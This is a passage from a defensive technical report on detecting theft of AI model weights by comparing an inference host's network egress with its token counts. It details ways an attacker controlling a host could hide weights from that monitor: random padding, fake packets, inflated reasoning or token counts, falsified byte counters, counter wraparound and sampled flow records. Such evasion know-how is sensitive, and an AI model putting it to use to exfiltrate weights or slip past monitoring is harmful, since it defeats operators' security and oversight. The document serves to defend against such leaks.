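However, the ratio varies. With matching adapters, general chat takes about twice as many bits per token as roleplay, so a shift in customer requests could double the text bytes without changing the token count. This error is much larger in percentage terms than the byte model's error for uncompressed streams, but it is only about 0.1 MB per million tokens, compared with 4.6 MB for a switch from code to Hindi in plain text. Operators using model-based compression should therefore set the tolerance in bytes.

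The error is far larger if the operator doesn't know whether a host compresses its streams. Suppose the byte model assumes they are uncompressed and predicts 355 MB an hour. An attacker who controls the host could turn on gzip for every client that accepts it. If all of them do, the answers take up only 117 MB, and the attacker can send 238 MB of weights an hour without exceeding the prediction. Changing the number of tokens per event can hide traffic in the same way.

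A trusted gateway can prevent a compromised host from hiding data in compressed responses in one of two ways. The simpler way is for hosts to send only uncompressed text, which the gateway counts and then compresses for the client. The link between host and gateway then carries more bytes, which makes a leak on that link less conspicuous. Alternatively, the host compresses the response, and the gateway decompresses it and counts the text again. Because gzip allows many valid encodings of the same text, and a compromised host could hide data in its choice among them, the gateway also recompresses the text with the same software and settings and compares the two lengths. With arithmetic coding, the gateway doesn't need to recompress the text. It has to compute every token's probability to decode the message, and it can use those probabilities to calculate the expected length to within a few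 bytes.

A message that decodes without an error may not be an answer. Encrypted weights look like random bits, and an arithmetic decoder turns random bits into fluent text unrelated to the prompt. Stolen weights sent this way would still show up in the gateway's token count. At 1.4 bits per token, 36 MB of weights would decode to about 210 million tokens, while the host normally delivers 1 million an hour.

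### Why providers pad their responses

Encryption hides a message's content but not its length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that with current methods, the encrypted data is as long as the original plus a small constant. When a service streams one token per event, anyone observing the connection can therefore determine each token's length.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into sentences. It accurately reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's responses and identified the topic of 55%. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried only to recognise the topic, using the sizes and timing of encrypted messages. They recorded responses to 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering and to more than 11,000 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to tell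 them apart. For 17 of 28 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could pick out 5 to 20% of the conversations on the topic without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. They extrapolated this from a test set in which the topic was much more common.

Providers responded by adding random padding. After Weiss and colleagues reported the problem, Cloudflare began adding a random-length string to each streamed token for all customers of two of its AI services. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding in 2025. OpenAI's documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* says that clients can turn the padding off to save bandwidth if they trust the network, but it gives no maximum length for the padding. In *complex object streaming*, a test recording of a GPT-5 stream from November 2025, the first event has ten characters of padding. A second recording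 with the same title, of GPT-4o mini, has nine.

Another defence is to put several tokens into one event. McDonald and Bar Or simulated this and found that groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, though GPT-4o mini remained easy to attack. Some providers already grouped tokens, probably for other reasons. In the measurements, which predate the fixes, OpenAI's models sent about one token per event, Claude 3 Haiku six, Gemini 2.5 Pro 18 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 55. With the envelope and header sizes assumed earlier, that is a range from 355 bytes per token down to about 10. Grouping is the only defence that also reduces egress, so it helps the byte comparison as well as the customer's privacy.

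The third defence injected fake packets at random moments, which typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Against GPT-4o mini, each of the three defences reduced the classifier's score only from about 98% to between 93% and 95%.

### Padding from the host and padding from the gateway

Random padding adds a predictable amount to egress over many events because the variation averages out. If a host adds between 0 and 20 random characters to each event, with every length equally likely, a million events contain about 10 MB of padding, with a typical deviation of only about 6 kB. The field's name and punctuation add another 17 bytes per event, so the byte model should include an extra 27 MB per million padded events. Because clients can turn padding off, the operator has to count padded and unpadded events separately.

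Nobody outside the host can tell whether the padding is random. An attacker could replace the random characters with encrypted weights, which look just as random, and the residual would stay at zero. Ten characters from a 64-character alphabet hold 7.5 bytes, so a thousand hosts that each send a million events an hour could move 7.5 GB an hour, or a terabyte in less than six days. The attacker would have to receive those responses, for example by posing as a customer. If a host can also send data to other addresses, the attacker could instead leave the padding out of customers' responses, which few customers would notice, and use all 27 MB per host to send data elsewhere.

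Fake packets are much worse. If they double the traffic of a host that normally sends 355 MB an hour, they add 355 MB an hour of capacity that generated tokens don't account for. A thousand such hosts could use that capacity to send out a terabyte in under three hours, with each still matching a byte model that allows for fake packets.

For this reason, hosts should send no padding, and the gateway should add it before traffic goes to the client. Any padding on the link between host and gateway then counts as surplus. The eavesdroppers that providers worry about most, such as internet providers or someone on the same wireless network, are on the client's side of the gateway, so the padding still protects customers from them. On the inner link, the host can mix tokens from many customers in one packet, which hides the length of any single token. Padding traffic on a separate machine is also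 an established approach. McDonald and Bar Or describe NetShaper, which runs on a machine in the network path and adjusts packet sizes and timing for several applications at once.

If the host has to add the padding itself, a fixed event length is easier to check than a random one. If every event is exactly 300 bytes, a million events take up 300 MB plus headers, whatever the text. The padding bytes must also be fixed, for instance all zeros, and a trusted machine has to decrypt the events and check the padding, because otherwise it could carry model weights. The server has to compress first, then pad, then encrypt. If it compresses after padding, gzip removes the zeros and the lengths vary again.

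The strictest form of padding sends packets of one size at a constant rate, using dummy packets when there is no data to send. An eavesdropper then learns very little, but the number of bytes is the same however much customers use the service, so comparing it with token counts is uninformative. An operator who pads this way has to compare token counts with the bytes that enter the gateway, before the gateway adds the padding.

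## Retries, cancelled requests, hidden tokens and traffic without tokens

An operator can use any of three token counts in the byte model to predict traffic. Generated tokens are all the tokens the model produced, delivered tokens are those the host sent to the client, and billed tokens are those the customer pays for. For a plain 500-token answer, all three counts are 500. They differ when the model reasons before it answers, a client disconnects early or the host sends the same text twice.

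Only delivered tokens predict egress bytes. A token counts as delivered once it leaves the host, even if the network then loses it. A byte model that counts tokens the host never sent predicts too much traffic, which leaves a negative residual, or deficit. Bytes that leave without any new token create a surplus. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume one token per event and 355 bytes per token.

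### What the counters include

The next table lists the main counters in the API documentation of OpenAI, in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* and in vLLM's *Production Metrics*.

| Counter | What it counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: output tokens | Every generated token, including reasoning and formatting tokens |
| Anthropic: output tokens | The answer and the full reasoning, but not the summary of the reasoning that a client may receive |
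| vLLM: generation tokens | Tokens the model generated |
| vLLM: draft tokens | Tokens proposed in speculative decoding, including rejected ones |
| vLLM: accepted tokens | Proposed tokens that the large model accepted |

None of these counters gives the number of tokens the host sent. Subtracting the reasoning tokens from the total gives only an estimate because, according to OpenAI, some models also generate formatting tokens to mark the boundaries of messages and tool calls. These don't appear in the text, and the usage record doesn't necessarily list them separately. Their number varies, so OpenAI advises against assuming a fixed difference between reported and visible tokens.

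In a user's example in the OpenAI forum thread *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, the model answered "Hello, world!", which is four tokens, but the API reported 214 completion tokens. Of the other 210, 192 were reasoning tokens and 18 were probably formatting.

Similar field names can also mean different things. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a user reported a response with 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175. The completion count evidently left out 142 tokens, whereas OpenAI's would have included them. Another user, in *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, found that the hosting company Groq reported zero reasoning tokens even when it delivered the reasoning. These are single users' reports, and the companies may have changed their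 counters since. An operator can avoid the problem by counting the delivered text.

### Reasoning tokens

Hidden reasoning usually causes the largest gap between generated and delivered tokens. OpenAI says reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the customer pays for the tokens and receives no answer. A user in the Google forum thread *Gemini-3-flash-preview* reported a call with 6,109 hidden tokens and no visible output.

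In a sample usage record from Anthropic, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning, leaving about 36 for the answer. At 355 bytes per token, a byte model that uses the billed count predicts 124 kB, but the answer takes only about 13 kB. The model overestimates the egress for this one short response by 111 kB.

Withheld reasoning can still produce some bytes. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each reasoning block has a signature field with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, even if the client chose not to see it. The client returns this copy with its next request so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI does something similar by default when it doesn't store the response.

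Neither company publishes the size of these fields per token. If the host encrypts four bytes of plain text per token and encodes the result in base64, each reasoning token takes about 5.3 bytes. An answer with 10,000 reasoning tokens would then include a 53 kB encrypted field. A byte model based only on the visible answer would count those 53 kB as a surplus, while one that treated the reasoning as streamed text would predict 3.55 MB. The byte model therefore needs a separate term for the field's measured length. A gateway can't read the field without the key, so it is safer for the host to send the reasoning to the gateway unencrypted and let the gateway encrypt it.

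Summaries create another small surplus. Anthropic can return a readable summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, and doesn't charge for it, so the billed count leaves out this delivered text. If the summarising model runs on another machine, the host must also send it the full reasoning over the internal network.

Whether reasoning adds to the byte count also depends on where the operator removes it. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, sends reasoning to clients in a separate output field, where it uses bytes like any other text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises operators not to show that model's raw reasoning to end users. If the host removes the reasoning, none of it counts toward the host's egress. If the gateway removes it, the reasoning crosses the link between host and gateway but not the link to the client. The delivered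 token count therefore has to come from the same link as the byte count.

### Cancelled streams, discarded answers and rejected drafts

Closing a page or pressing a stop button may not stop the model. OpenAI tells clients to cancel an ordinary response by closing the connection, but a background response continues after the connection closes, and the client has to stop it with a separate cancel call. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* restricts that call to background responses. Ordinary streams may not always stop either. In the OpenAI forum thread *Responses API*, a user reported that a stored response appeared ten minutes after they had closed the connection.

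Suppose a client disconnects after receiving 200 tokens of a 2,000-token answer. If the model finishes the answer anyway, it generates 1,800 tokens that the host doesn't send, a deficit of 639 kB. If the client fetches the stored answer an hour later, the first hour has a deficit and the second has a surplus.

vLLM keeps part of the record needed to correct this. vLLM's *Metrics* includes "abort" among the reasons for a request to end, and vLLM's source code defines a record for each finished request with its identifier, the reason it ended and the number of generated tokens. The operator also needs a delivery offset, the position of the last token the host sent. In the example, the offset is 200, so the byte model allows for 200 tokens.

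Discarded answers cause a smaller deficit. Some interfaces let a client request several candidate answers and receive only the best one. OpenAI's *What is the difference between prompt tokens and completion tokens* explains that the completion count includes all the candidates. With three candidates of 500 tokens each, the model generates 1,500 tokens and the host returns 500. The server can't stream an answer before choosing one, so the 1,000 discarded tokens would have added only about 4 kB of text. If the client asks for all three answers, there is no deficit. OpenAI's pro mode also bills for all the model work behind an answer, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this includes discarded answers.

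Rejected drafts cause a deficit only if the operator uses the wrong counter. In each round of speculative decoding, a small model might propose four tokens, and the large model might accept three and add one of its own. At that rate, generating a million tokens takes 250,000 rounds and a million draft tokens, of which 250,000 are rejected. An operator who adds draft tokens to generated tokens would double the prediction. One who counts only accepted tokens would miss the 250,000 that the large model added and see a surplus.

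vLLM's generation counter avoids both errors. In an older version of its source code, vLLM adds the number of new tokens in each step's output, which doesn't include rejected drafts. vLLM may also pause a request to free memory for others, but it reuses the tokens it has already generated, so it doesn't count them twice.

### Retransmissions, retries and replays

A host can send the same text more than once for three reasons, and only one of them involves new tokens.

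**Retransmission.** If a packet gets lost, TCP sends the same bytes again, which adds to egress without changing the token count. A host that normally sends 355 MB an hour sends about 0.36 MB extra at a packet loss rate of 0.1%, and about 7 MB extra at 2%. TCP numbers every byte in a connection, so a monitor outside the host can recognise a retransmission by its repeated numbers. If the monitor keeps a copy of the first packet, it can also check that the content is the same. Clients' wireless connections lose more packets than a data centre network does, but those losses don't affect the host's traffic if a gateway handles the clients' connections.

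**Client retry.** If a client gives up waiting and resubmits its prompt, the model generates a second answer, often with different wording and length. Both answers use tokens and bytes, so the residual stays at zero as long as the operator counts both. A billing record may omit a failed first attempt. If that attempt broke off after 300 tokens, measured egress would exceed the bytes predicted from billed tokens by about 107 kB.

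**Replay.** Some services can resume an interrupted stream without running the model again. OpenAI numbers the events in a stream, and a client that reconnects to a background response sends the last number it received. The server then continues from the next event, resending any part of the answer that was lost in transit.

An operator can distinguish these cases by giving each generation its own identifier and recording which tokens each connection carried. Suppose a connection breaks after the host has sent the first 300 tokens of a 500-token answer, but the client has received only 250. The client resumes the stream, and later resubmits the prompt and gets a 480-token answer.

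| Delivery | Generation | New tokens | Token range sent | Tokens sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First connection | A | 500 | 1 to 300 | 300 |
| Replay | A | 0 | 251 to 500 | 250 |
| Client retry | B | 480 | 1 to 480 | 480 |
| **Total** | | **980** | | **1,030** |

The 50 repeated tokens account for about 18 kB. A byte model that uses generated tokens would show those bytes as a surplus. If the log merged A and B because their prompts match, it would drop 480 tokens and create a false surplus of 170 kB. The token ranges also let a trusted machine check that tokens 251 to 300 are the same in both deliveries.

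The service may also send short keepalive events to stop a quiet connection from closing. OpenAI numbers these separately, so their numbers can't be used as positions in the answer, and the byte model has to count them as extra events. In the forum thread *[stream, background] This response can no longer be streamed*, a user received an error because the response was more than five minutes old. A time limit like this shortens the period in which a client can replay an answer, but it doesn't limit the number of replays during that period.

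### Cached answers, errors and monitoring traffic

If a server stores complete answers and reuses them for identical requests, it sends each reused answer without generating any tokens. A cached 500-token answer adds 177.5 kB if the host streams it and about 2.8 kB if it doesn't. The operator should log each reuse as a delivery with its own identifier. Prompt caching only saves the host from processing the start of a prompt again. The model still generates a new answer, so the cached tokens in usage records don't affect the residual.

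However, moving a prompt's key-value cache between hosts can generate a lot of traffic. Some systems process the prompt on one host and generate the answer on another, so the first host sends the second this cache, which holds the intermediate results from processing the prompt. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 330 kB per prompt token at 16-bit precision, so a 100,000-token prompt produces about 33 GB. Some newer model designs need much less. vLLM has a counter for the size of these transfers. Because the transfers are so much larger than the text, they should use a separate network with no route to the outside, and the operator should count them separately.

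Clients can also create traffic by polling for the status of a response. OpenAI's example code for background responses polls every two seconds, so a five-minute task produces 150 status replies. If each reply takes 1 kB, they total 150 kB, compared with 2 kB for the text of a 500-token answer. If a separate machine stores the responses and answers the status requests, none of this traffic comes from the inference host.

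Error messages are small, but a faulty client can trigger thousands of them. If a client sends 100 invalid requests per second and each reply takes 700 bytes with headers, the host sends 252 MB an hour. An operator can count most errors by their HTTP status code, but this misses failures in the middle of a stream, because the server has already sent a success code. The German AI company Aleph Alpha sends two extra events and an end marker when a stream fails, so the byte model has to include them.

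Health checks, which test whether a host still responds, add little traffic. One 300-byte reply every five seconds comes to about 0.2 MB an hour. Telemetry can add much more. vLLM publishes its counters on a web page for a monitoring program to read. With around 25 histograms of 20 lines each and 90 bytes per line, the page is about 45 kB, so reading it every second adds 162 MB an hour. That is nearly half the traffic of a host that streams a million tokens an hour, and about 30 times that of a host that sends the same number as whole replies. Reading the page every 15 seconds would reduce this to 11 MB an hour. The operator can measure the page's size and put the traffic on a management network.

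Restarting vLLM usually resets its token counters to zero, so any tokens generated since the last reading are lost from the count. If the monitoring program reads the counters once a minute, a busy host can lose up to 16,700 tokens from the count, which leaves about 5.9 MB of egress with no matching tokens. The operator can recover the missing counts from a per-request log kept on another machine.

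### Acknowledgements of long prompts

A host sends data even while receiving a prompt, because TCP requires the receiver to confirm what has arrived. The receiver does this with small packets that contain headers but no text.

Take a 400 kB prompt, which is about 100,000 tokens by the four-characters-per-token rule in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them*. A full packet holds about 1,460 bytes of data, slightly less with TCP timestamps, so the prompt arrives in about 274 packets. If the host acknowledges every second packet, it sends about 137 acknowledgements. Each is 70 bytes long with the Ethernet, IPv4 and TCP header sizes assumed earlier:

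**400,000 ÷ 1,460 ÷ 2 ≈ 137 acknowledgements**

**137 × 70 bytes ≈ 9.6 kB**

A 500-token answer contains 2 kB of text, and the acknowledgements take nearly five times as many bytes. They add about 5% to a streamed answer of 177.5 kB, but are 3.5 times as large as the same answer sent unstreamed. A host that receives 2,000 such prompts an hour sends 19 MB of acknowledgements, more than half the size of the 36 MB leak in the earlier examples.

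Many network cards and operating systems merge incoming packets before TCP processes them, so the host sends fewer acknowledgements. If they merge packets into blocks of up to 64 kB and the host acknowledges each block once, the same prompt needs only seven acknowledgements, or about 0.5 kB. The byte model therefore shouldn't use a fixed number of bytes per prompt token. A switch or a monitor outside the host can instead count outgoing TCP packets that contain no data.

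### Why deficits are dangerous

A deficit that looks harmless can let an attacker send out weights, because the host can send extra bytes until its traffic reaches the byte model's prediction. Suppose the operator bases the prediction on generated tokens, and a host delivers a million tokens an hour with the same share of reasoning as in Anthropic's sample record. The language model then also generates about 8.7 million hidden tokens, which the host doesn't have to send. At 355 bytes each, they raise the predicted traffic by 3.1 GB an hour. A thousand hosts could use this allowance to send out a terabyte in about 20 minutes without showing a surplus.

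The attacker doesn't need to falsify anything in this example, because the hidden tokens are real. An attacker who can also change the host's reports, as discussed in the next section, can invent more reasoning tokens to make the allowance as large as needed.

Counting events independently reduces the problem, because the byte model then adds only four bytes of text for each hidden token. But 8.7 million hidden tokens an hour still add about 35 MB to the hourly allowance, almost exactly the size of the earlier leak. The allowance must therefore depend on delivered tokens, with separate terms for encrypted reasoning and other measured traffic.

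Operators also shouldn't let deficits cancel surpluses when they add up residuals. If one cancelled stream leaves a deficit of 639 kB, an attacker can send 639 kB of weights on another connection and the total is still zero. With delivery offsets, the cancelled stream leaves no deficit. A deficit that remains after these corrections means the byte model is wrong or somebody has changed how the host sends its answers.

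### Cases and corrections

The deficits in this table arise if the byte model counts generated or draft tokens. The surpluses arise if it counts only the first delivery of each visible answer and leaves out other traffic.

| Case | Sign | Size in the examples | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld reasoning | Deficit | 111 kB for 312 tokens | Count delivered text |
| Encrypted reasoning | Surplus | 53 kB per 10,000 reasoning tokens | Measure the field's length |
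| Cancelled stream | Deficit | 639 kB for 1,800 unsent tokens | Record the last token sent |
| Discarded candidates | Deficit | 4 kB for 1,000 tokens | Count only returned answers |
| Draft tokens | Deficit | Doubles the token count | Leave draft tokens out |
| TCP retransmission | Surplus | 0.36 MB an hour at 0.1% loss | Check for repeated TCP byte numbers |
| Client retry | None if both answers count | 170 kB surplus if the log merges them | Give each generation its own identifier |
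| Replay | Surplus | 18 kB for 50 repeated tokens | Record the token range on each connection |
| Cached answer | Surplus | 177.5 kB if streamed | Log each reuse as a delivery |
| Key-value cache transfer | Surplus | 33 GB per 100,000-token prompt | Use a separate network and counter |
| Status requests | Surplus | 150 kB for a five-minute task | Count them, or answer them on another machine |
| Error messages | Surplus | 252 MB an hour from one faulty client | Count error replies and error events |
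| Health checks | Surplus | 0.2 MB an hour | Add a fixed allowance |
| Telemetry | Surplus | 11 to 162 MB an hour | Measure it on a management network |
| Counter reset | Surplus | Up to 5.9 MB per restart | Keep request logs on another machine |
| Acknowledgements | Surplus | 0.5 to 9.6 kB per 400 kB prompt | Count TCP packets without data |

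## Where bytes and tokens must be counted

An attacker who controls a host can falsify anything the host reports, so the byte count, the token count, and the program that compares them must not depend on software the attacker controls.

### How a compromised host passes its own check

A host that delivers 1 million tokens an hour at 355 bytes each sends 355 MB. If it also leaks 36 MB of weights in that hour, it sends 391 MB, and an accurate comparison shows the 36 MB surplus. If the operator relies on the host's own reports, the attacker can hide the surplus by underreporting bytes or overreporting tokens.

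| What the host reports | Bytes | Tokens | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 391 MB | 1,000,000 | 355 MB | 36 MB |
| Too few bytes | 355 MB | 1,000,000 | 355 MB | 0 |
| Too many tokens | 391 MB | 1,101,400 | 391 MB | 0 |

Malicious software in the operating system can lower the byte count by leaving its own packets out of the counters. It may not even need to tamper with the counters, because some fast networking software sends packets straight to the network card, bypassing the operating system's ordinary counters. The host can raise the token count just by writing a larger number in its usage records, and an extra 10% is easy to overlook on a service whose traffic changes every hour. If the comparison itself runs on the host, the attacker can replace it with a program that always reports zero difference.

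Moving only one counter off the host doesn't help much, because the attacker can falsify the count the host still reports. The attacker can inflate the token count if a switch counts only the bytes, or underreport the bytes if a gateway counts only the tokens.

### Six places to count bytes

The next table compares six counting points. The second column uses the earlier assumption of 101 header bytes per packet.

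| Counting point | Header bytes counted | Link to a request | What it misses | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host operating system | Usually 97 | Yes | Packets that bypass the operating system | All software on the host |
| Hypervisor | Usually 97 | By connection | Network cards assigned directly to a virtual machine | The hypervisor and its administrators |
| Network processor | 101 | By connection | The host's other network ports | The card's firmware and its administrators |
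| Switch port | 101 | None from port totals | The host's other cables | The switch's software and its administrators |
| Passive tap | 101 | By connection | The host's other cables | The splitter and the device that counts |
| Gateway software | 0 | Yes | Everything sent elsewhere | The gateway's software and its administrators |

A hypervisor is the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. An attacker inside a virtual machine can't change the hypervisor's counters without breaking out of that machine. But operators often give virtual machines direct access to a network card for speed, and those packets bypass the hypervisor's software.

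A network processor is a network card with its own processor and operating system. It can count every packet that passes through it, even if the attacker controls the host's operating system. However, the card sits inside the host and constantly exchanges data with it, so the operator has to make sure the host can't reconfigure the card or replace its firmware.

The switch port is the first place outside the host's case where bytes can be counted. But a switch is also a programmable computer with remote logins, so an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password may be able to reach both the host and the switch. To reduce this risk, the operator should use separate accounts and a separate management network for switches.

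The host's byte count is still useful as a cross-check. If, after correcting for headers, the host reports 355 MB and the switch reports 391 MB, the host is broken or somebody has tampered with it.

The correction for headers matters because the counting points include different layers. The operating system's count usually leaves out the four-byte Ethernet checksum, which the card adds later. At one packet per token, this omits 4 MB per million tokens. Gateway software that reads the web response counts none of the packet headers, which omits 101 MB. Its count also leaves out retransmissions, because the network software discards them before the gateway reads the response.

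### Switch counters, flow records and sampling

A switch normally keeps a running total of the bytes received on each port, and the operator subtracts the previous reading from the current one to get the bytes for each interval. A host's egress is incoming traffic at the switch port, so the operator needs the incoming counter. By the usual definition, the total includes the Ethernet header and checksum.

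The operator should read only 64-bit byte counters. A 32-bit counter returns to zero after 4.3 GB, so if the attacker sends exactly 4,294,967,296 extra bytes between two readings, the second reading is the same as it would have been without them. Sending that many bytes takes a third of a second on a link of 100 gigabits per second. At the same speed, a 64-bit counter would take 47 years to return to zero.

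Port totals show how much a host sent but not where. Flow records list the addresses, port numbers and byte count for each connection, so an operator can separate answers sent to the gateway from, say, telemetry or a connection to an unknown machine. They normally count from the IP header onward, omitting the 18 Ethernet bytes in each packet. If the byte model includes those bytes, it overpredicts by 18 MB per million packets, and the attacker can use this to hide half of the 36 MB leak.

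Flow records still don't identify individual requests, because one connection can carry many answers at once. They can also distort the timing of long connections, because some devices write a record only when a connection ends or after a fixed interval. The bytes from a ten-minute stream may therefore all appear in the last minute.

On fast links, switches often examine only a random sample of packets and multiply the result. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of sampled packets. The following figures are for a host that sends a million packets of 355 bytes an hour:

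| Sampling rate | Packets sampled per hour | Typical error | In bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2% | 11 MB |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 36 MB |

When one packet in 10,000 is sampled, the typical error is as large as the leak. At one in 1,000, the leak is about three times the typical error, so it might stand out, but a 10 MB leak wouldn't. If the host sends each reply whole, in two packets, 2,000 replies make only 4,000 packets an hour, and sampling one in 1,000 catches about four of them.

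Sampling is more accurate for totals across many hosts. A thousand such hosts produce 100,000 samples an hour even at a sampling rate of one in 10,000, which reduces the error to about 0.3%. Sampled records can therefore show a leak spread evenly across all the hosts, but checking a single host requires a full count.

### Passive taps

A passive tap copies traffic without a computer in the path. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, 2026) describes the simplest kind as two optical fibres with their glass cores fused together. Part of the light continues to its destination and the rest goes to a monitoring device. This tap has no software to attack, and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

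The monitoring device needs electronics to turn light into bits and count them. Cankaya recommends keeping its logic minimal and non-programmable, so that it reads packet headers but never interprets the content. For more assurance, several devices from different suppliers can process the same traffic and compare results. An operator could do the same with byte counts, so that an attacker would have to compromise every device in the same way.

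Cankaya's proposal would let rival states check each other's AI computing. This is a harder problem than theft by an intruder, because the party being checked owns the data centre and may be cheating. The taps therefore send the other side only hashes, short fingerprints of the traffic that don't reveal its content. An operator checking its own hosts can read the byte counts directly and doesn't need this part of the design.

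Taps are an established technology. Cankaya's examples include the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and record the traffic on its trading network. For AI data centres, Cankaya lists open questions, including what their incoming and outgoing traffic consists of. The cost estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the expected traffic from customers' requests. It is also unsettled whether passive splitting works reliably at the highest optical speeds. This mainly affects the links between accelerators and to storage, which are much faster than the link that carries answers.

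A tap alone can't show which bytes belong to which request. Cankaya follows a single request through the system and notes that its answer passes the tap mixed with remote logins, file transfers and other customers' traffic. In that design, the data centre's owner lists which bytes belong to which object, and a separate machine checks the list against the recorded traffic. A host could supply a similar list to help the operator investigate a surplus, but the comparison shouldn't rely on it because it would only be the host's claim.

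### Network ports outside the count

A counter on one cable measures only the traffic on that cable. An AI server often has separate network cards for customer traffic, storage and communication between accelerators, as well as a small management port for remote repairs. If the operator counts only customer traffic, an attacker can send data out through another port, where a 400-gigabit-per-second link would carry a terabyte in 20 seconds.

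Putting a counter on every cable is expensive. Cankaya instead draws a boundary around a group of a few hundred accelerators and monitors only the links that cross it. Transfers between the accelerators, including the key-value caches from the previous section, stay inside the boundary and don't need counting. This works only if no unmonitored link crosses the boundary, so somebody has to physically inspect the cabling and keep inspecting it.

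Counting bytes at two points on the same route helps locate a leak. If, for example, the switch counts 391 MB coming from a host but only 355 MB of that host's traffic reaches the gateway, the other 36 MB must have gone somewhere else, and the flow records may show where. If all 391 MB reached the gateway, any bytes beyond what the token count explains are in the traffic that was supposed to carry answers.

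### Three sources for the token count

The operator can get a token count from the host, from the billing system or from a gateway that recounts the text. The host's report fails the rule at the start of this section, and the billing record often fails it too, because the billing system may copy the number from the host's usage record. The copy is on a trusted machine, but the number still came from the host. The operator must find out which program first produced a count to decide whether it is independent.

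Research on overcharging shows that a reported token count is hard to check afterwards. Only the machine that runs the model sees which tokens it generated, so a company can misreport the count to its customers, as in this research, and an intruder on the host can misreport it to the company during a theft.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim that the model used four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer receives the same word either way and can't tell how many tokens the model used.

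If nobody checks, a dishonest host can report every character as a separate token, which multiplies the count for English text by roughly four to five. But a model would hardly ever generate such a sequence, and an auditor who knows the model's probabilities could notice. Velasco and colleagues therefore wrote a program that splits some of the tokens and reports the result only if the model could plausibly have generated it. They judged plausibility by top-*p* sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before choosing one and discards more when *p* is lower. They tested the program on 600 prompts from a public chatbot site.

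The next table gives their results for a small Llama model at a setting that makes its output more random than usual. The last column converts the invented tokens into bytes for a host that delivers 1 million tokens an hour at 355 bytes each.

| Value of *p* | Highest overcount | Extra allowance per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.2% | 40 MB |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 6.4 MB |
| 0.90 | 0.28% | 1.0 MB |

In the worst case, plausible overcounting would hide the whole 36 MB leak. With common sampling settings it would hide much less, though a thousand hosts at 6.4 MB each would still leak a terabyte in about a week.

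Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character to remove the incentive to overcharge, since the number of characters is the same however the text is split into tokens. An operator can likewise count bytes of text when predicting egress. If a trusted machine counts the text and the events, the number of tokens no longer affects the prediction, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing tokens.

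### Statistical audits of reported counts

When an auditor can't see the traffic, a statistical test may still reveal an inflated count. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, assume that the auditor knows the model's next-token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts the estimate from the reported count. The difference, *E*, is the evidence from that answer. The auditor then updates a running score, which starts at 1:

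**new score = old score × (1 + λ × E)**

λ sets how much each answer affects the score. If the host is honest, *E* averages zero, so the score has no tendency to grow. If the host overcounts, the score tends to grow. The auditor raises an alarm when the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest host below 5%. For example, with λ = 0.02 and five invented tokens per answer, each answer multiplies the score by 1.1, and the score passes 20 after 32 answers. In the experiments, the test caught dishonest reports within about 70 answers.

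*Token Inflation* (2026), a later paper, reports that a provider can evade this test by mixing overcounts with undercounts. This can raise the net total by 51% without detection, even when the auditor can read the full text. The paper also describes attacks on two other auditing methods, and concludes that stronger guarantees require tying each reported count to evidence of the computation that the provider can't fabricate.

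An operator is in a better position than these auditors because it owns the network and can read the outgoing text. A statistical test of the host's report is useful mainly for hidden reasoning that never leaves the host.

### Recounting tokens at the gateway

The gateway recounts the tokens by running the model's tokenizer on the text it forwards. The tokenizer is a small program that doesn't need the model's weights, so customers' text is the only thing on the gateway worth stealing.

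The recount won't always equal the number of generated tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that the most common type of tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but that many other token sequences produce the same text, and their number grows exponentially with its length. A model generates its tokens one at a time and can end up with one of these other sequences. The gateway receives only the resulting text, so it counts the tokens in the standard split.

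In practice, the gap between the two counts should be small. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that the standard split carries nearly all of the text's probability. However, the paper didn't test the larger models, and sampling more randomly makes unusual splits more frequent. The operator should therefore run trusted hosts on typical requests and measure how often the counts differ.

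The gateway can also introduce differences in the token count. If it tokenizes each event separately, it may split a word that the tokenizer would keep whole, so it should assemble the full answer first. A stream that breaks off mid-word can leave a fragment that splits into different tokens. The gateway's tokenizer must also match the model exactly, so every model update needs a matching update on the gateway. The recount leaves out formatting tokens and withheld reasoning, as a count of delivered tokens should.

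Suppose the model used an unusual split for one token in a thousand, and each such split added one token. The host would then generate 1,001,000 tokens for every million the gateway counts. A byte model that assigned 355 bytes to every token would be off by 0.36 MB. This error disappears if the gateway counts text bytes and events directly, and the recount is then used only to check the host's report.

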